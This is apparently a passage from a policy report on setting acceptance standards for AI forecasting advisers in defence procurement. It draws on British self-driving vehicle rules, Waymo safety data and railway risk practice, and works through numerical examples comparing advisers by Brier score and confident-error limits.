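Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

These aims can conflict. A vehicle that is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one might well reduce accidents but would not meet the first aim. A vehicle as safe as a careful driver would meet the first aim but could fail the second if it led people to travel much more by road.

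The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard. It says that meeting this standard should also make the roads safer, because the average driver is a lower standard: the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The paper rejects a higher standard because nobody has defined one that testers could measure, and because extra requirements would delay vehicles that should prevent accidents.

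The paper also rejects numerical targets, such as requiring a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures become available only after the government has had to decide whether to authorise the vehicle. Officials would therefore assess behaviour, such as how well a vehicle anticipates hazards, before authorisation and monitor safety outcomes every year afterwards. Under the draft, vehicle makers should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, which addresses the risk transfer described earlier.

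The weak point is the assumption that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver in tests will also be as safe as one, since it may still make unfamiliar errors. The UK Government plans the detailed regulations for the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, so there is no record yet of how the arrangement works in practice.

The most useful idea here for a defence buyer is the comparison with "careful and competent" analysts, who would be rested, have read the file and have followed procedure. They would probably score better than the staff average, and the buyer could measure their score by testing analysts under those conditions.

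### Accepting a system that is only somewhat better

The consultation paper's concern about delay resembles a 2017 argument by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. They modelled future road deaths and argued for allowing self-driving cars once they are somewhat safer than the average human driver. Waiting for nearly perfect cars would allow deaths that somewhat safer cars would have prevented. Developers may also improve the cars faster once they have experience from real roads.

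A buyer's decision depends largely on whether an early purchase would delay a better one. For example, an adviser on sale today might cut a headquarters' losses by 10 per cent, while one due in two years might cut them by 50 per cent.

| Choice over five years | Saving, in years of present losses |
|---|---|
| Buy now and keep it | 0.5 |
| Wait two years for the better adviser | 1.5 |
| Buy now and replace it after two years | 1.7 |

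If the headquarters cannot leave the five-year contract early, it should wait. If it can leave after two years, it should buy now, provided the extra purchase costs less than 0.2 years of losses.

Later data show that self-driving cars can be much safer than the average driver. The consultation paper cites research by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute, found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

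By September 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The company put the reduction at 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These two figures imply that the cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

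The size of the advantage depends on which crashes researchers count and where. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to Waymo's good average. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

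A careful driver would also be harder to beat than an average one. If careful driving by everyone would have prevented half the human crashes in the IIHS study, the human rate would be 2.03 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68 to 37 per cent. The cars would still comfortably meet the British standard.

These results support Kalra and Groves's view that waiting does harm. Because Waymo's cars are far better than human drivers, the results do not test the more controversial part of the argument, that regulators should allow cars that are only slightly better than people.

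Car makers also have a reason to release early that adviser vendors mostly lack. They can gather tens of millions of miles of evidence only in real traffic, whereas a side-by-side trial with the incumbent can measure an adviser's accuracy without putting anybody at risk.

Even a clear advantage over people does not oblige anyone to use a system. In *From Optional to Obligatory*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, the legal scholar Amelie Sophie Berz argues that under English negligence law, doctors who refuse to use a diagnostic device, or who overrule it, do not breach their duty of care merely because the device beats doctors in tests. A doctor may not know whether the test data resemble their own patients. The doctor also has to compare the device with their own judgement, which may be better than the average doctor's.

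Berz thinks a duty to use a device would usually require information about its data and limitations, and a duty to follow its advice would depend on an explanation of how it reached the result. Guidance from an expert body could also help establish a duty.

The same reasoning allows a defence buyer to accept an adviser but is an argument against ordering officers to follow its advice. If the analysts average 0.15 and the adviser scores 0.14, an analyst with a record of 0.10 has good reason to overrule the adviser.

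### Three advisers and four rules

Suppose a headquarters tests three advisers. Its analysts have a Brier score of 0.15, the incumbent tool scores 0.20, and the fixed threshold is 0.12. The testers also count confident errors, defined here as forecasts that give a probability of at least 95 per cent to something that turns out false. For simplicity, the margins are zero and the measured scores are exact.

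| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Confident errors, as a share of all forecasts | 0.5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Fixed threshold (0.12) | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Human baseline (0.15) | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Incumbent comparison (0.20) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Human baseline and at most 1% confident errors | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The last rule rejects the adviser with the best Brier score, so the buyer needs to know what the ceiling on confident errors is worth. Let L be the loss when an attack hits an unprepared unit. By the earlier conversion, Y's better score saves 1.5 per cent of L per decision compared with X, or 150,000 if L is 10 million. However, Y also makes 25 more confident errors than X in every 1,000 decisions.

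The Brier score already includes the ordinary harm from those errors, so choosing X over Y makes sense only if each error does more than 6 million of additional harm (150,000 divided by 0.025). An error could do that much harm if officers send their reserves away whenever the adviser seems certain, or if one such failure makes them ignore good warnings for months. If officers treat a 95 per cent forecast much like an 80 per cent one, the buyer should probably choose Y.

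The next table shows which advisers pass if the ceiling or the analysts' score changes.

| Analysts' score | Ceiling of 0.4% | Ceiling of 1% | Ceiling of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | None | None | Y |
| 0.15 | None | X | X and Y |
| 0.18 | None | X and Z | X, Y and Z |

With the analysts at 0.15, any ceiling from 0.5 per cent to just under 3 per cent gives the same result, so the buyer does not need to set it precisely. The result is more sensitive to the baseline. If a short training course produced the gains of 6 to 11 per cent mentioned earlier, the analysts would move to between 0.141 and 0.134. X would just pass at 0.141 but fail at 0.134, in which case a buyer with a 1 per cent ceiling would have to reject all three advisers. If the analysts slipped to 0.18, Z would pass without having improved.

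The railway rules require explicit risk estimates to be robust enough that minor changes in assumptions do not significantly change the requirements. A defence buyer can do a similar check before signing the contract by working out the acceptance decision under several plausible baselines.

Borrowing a regulator's method for settling conflicts between the standards would also change the result. If the deciding standard is existing performance, as on the railways, all three advisers pass because they all beat 0.20. If the standard depends on novelty, as in air traffic, an unfamiliar type of adviser has to meet the fixed threshold, and only Y passes. The British approach would compare the advisers with careful and competent analysts. If those analysts score 0.13, again only Y passes. To reject Y, the buyer has to treat confident errors as a separate hazard, which the railway practice of listing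 hazards would encourage.

### The costs of combining rules

Each additional limit needs evidence. On the earlier assumptions, showing that X is no worse than the analysts takes about 1,390 questions. Showing that its rate of confident errors is below 1 per cent takes about 1,950, and X may get up to 12 of them confidently wrong. These figures give X about an 80 per cent chance of passing each test. The same questions can be used for both tests, so the buyer needs about 1,950 in total. Worst-case testing is additional to this.

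Each extra test, like each separate sector limit, makes a good adviser more likely to fail. An adviser with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests has a 51 per cent chance of passing all three. To restore an overall chance of 80 per cent, the buyer has to raise the chance of passing each test to about 93 per cent, which takes roughly 56 per cent more questions per test.

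A combination of standards can also rule out every bidder. If the buyer applies both the fixed threshold and the 1 per cent ceiling, Y fails the ceiling and the other two fail the threshold. The headquarters then keeps its incumbent tool, which costs 300,000 more per decision on average than X if L is 10 million. Before adding a limit, the buyer should be able to name a harm that the existing limits do not cover.

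The buyer can avoid rejecting every adviser by replacing the ceiling with a fixed penalty for each confident error. The buyer adds these penalties to the average loss implied by the Brier score and chooses the adviser with the lowest total.

| Charge per confident error | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 710,000 | 610,000 | 910,000 |
| 6 million | 730,000 | 730,000 | 930,000 |
| 10 million | 750,000 | 850,000 | 950,000 |

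This method always produces a winner, so the buyer still needs a minimum standard in case all the bids are poor. It also lets a vendor offset confident errors with better average accuracy, so it doesn't suit a buyer who considers such errors intolerable.

A combined rule also gives vendors more to argue about. Y's vendor can point to the best Brier score, and X's vendor can point to the ceiling. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold for advanced AI, each with its own purpose, but were unsure how many levels there should be. Here, the human baseline and the ceiling could decide which advisers are acceptable, and the fixed threshold could be an objective that earns a bidder extra credit. The contract should state the role of each standard before anybody sees the results.

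A combined rule should also state who can make an exception. A European railway company may disagree with its independent assessor, but it has to justify and document the disagreement. A commander who wants Y despite the ceiling could be required to do the same and sign the explanation.

The railway rules also limit repeated testing. Once a system has passed, no other assessor may reopen its safety report, as long as the system will run under the same conditions and the risk criteria are equivalent. An army could likewise accept the navy's test results for an adviser, but only if army officers will ask it similar questions and the army's limits are no stricter than the navy's.
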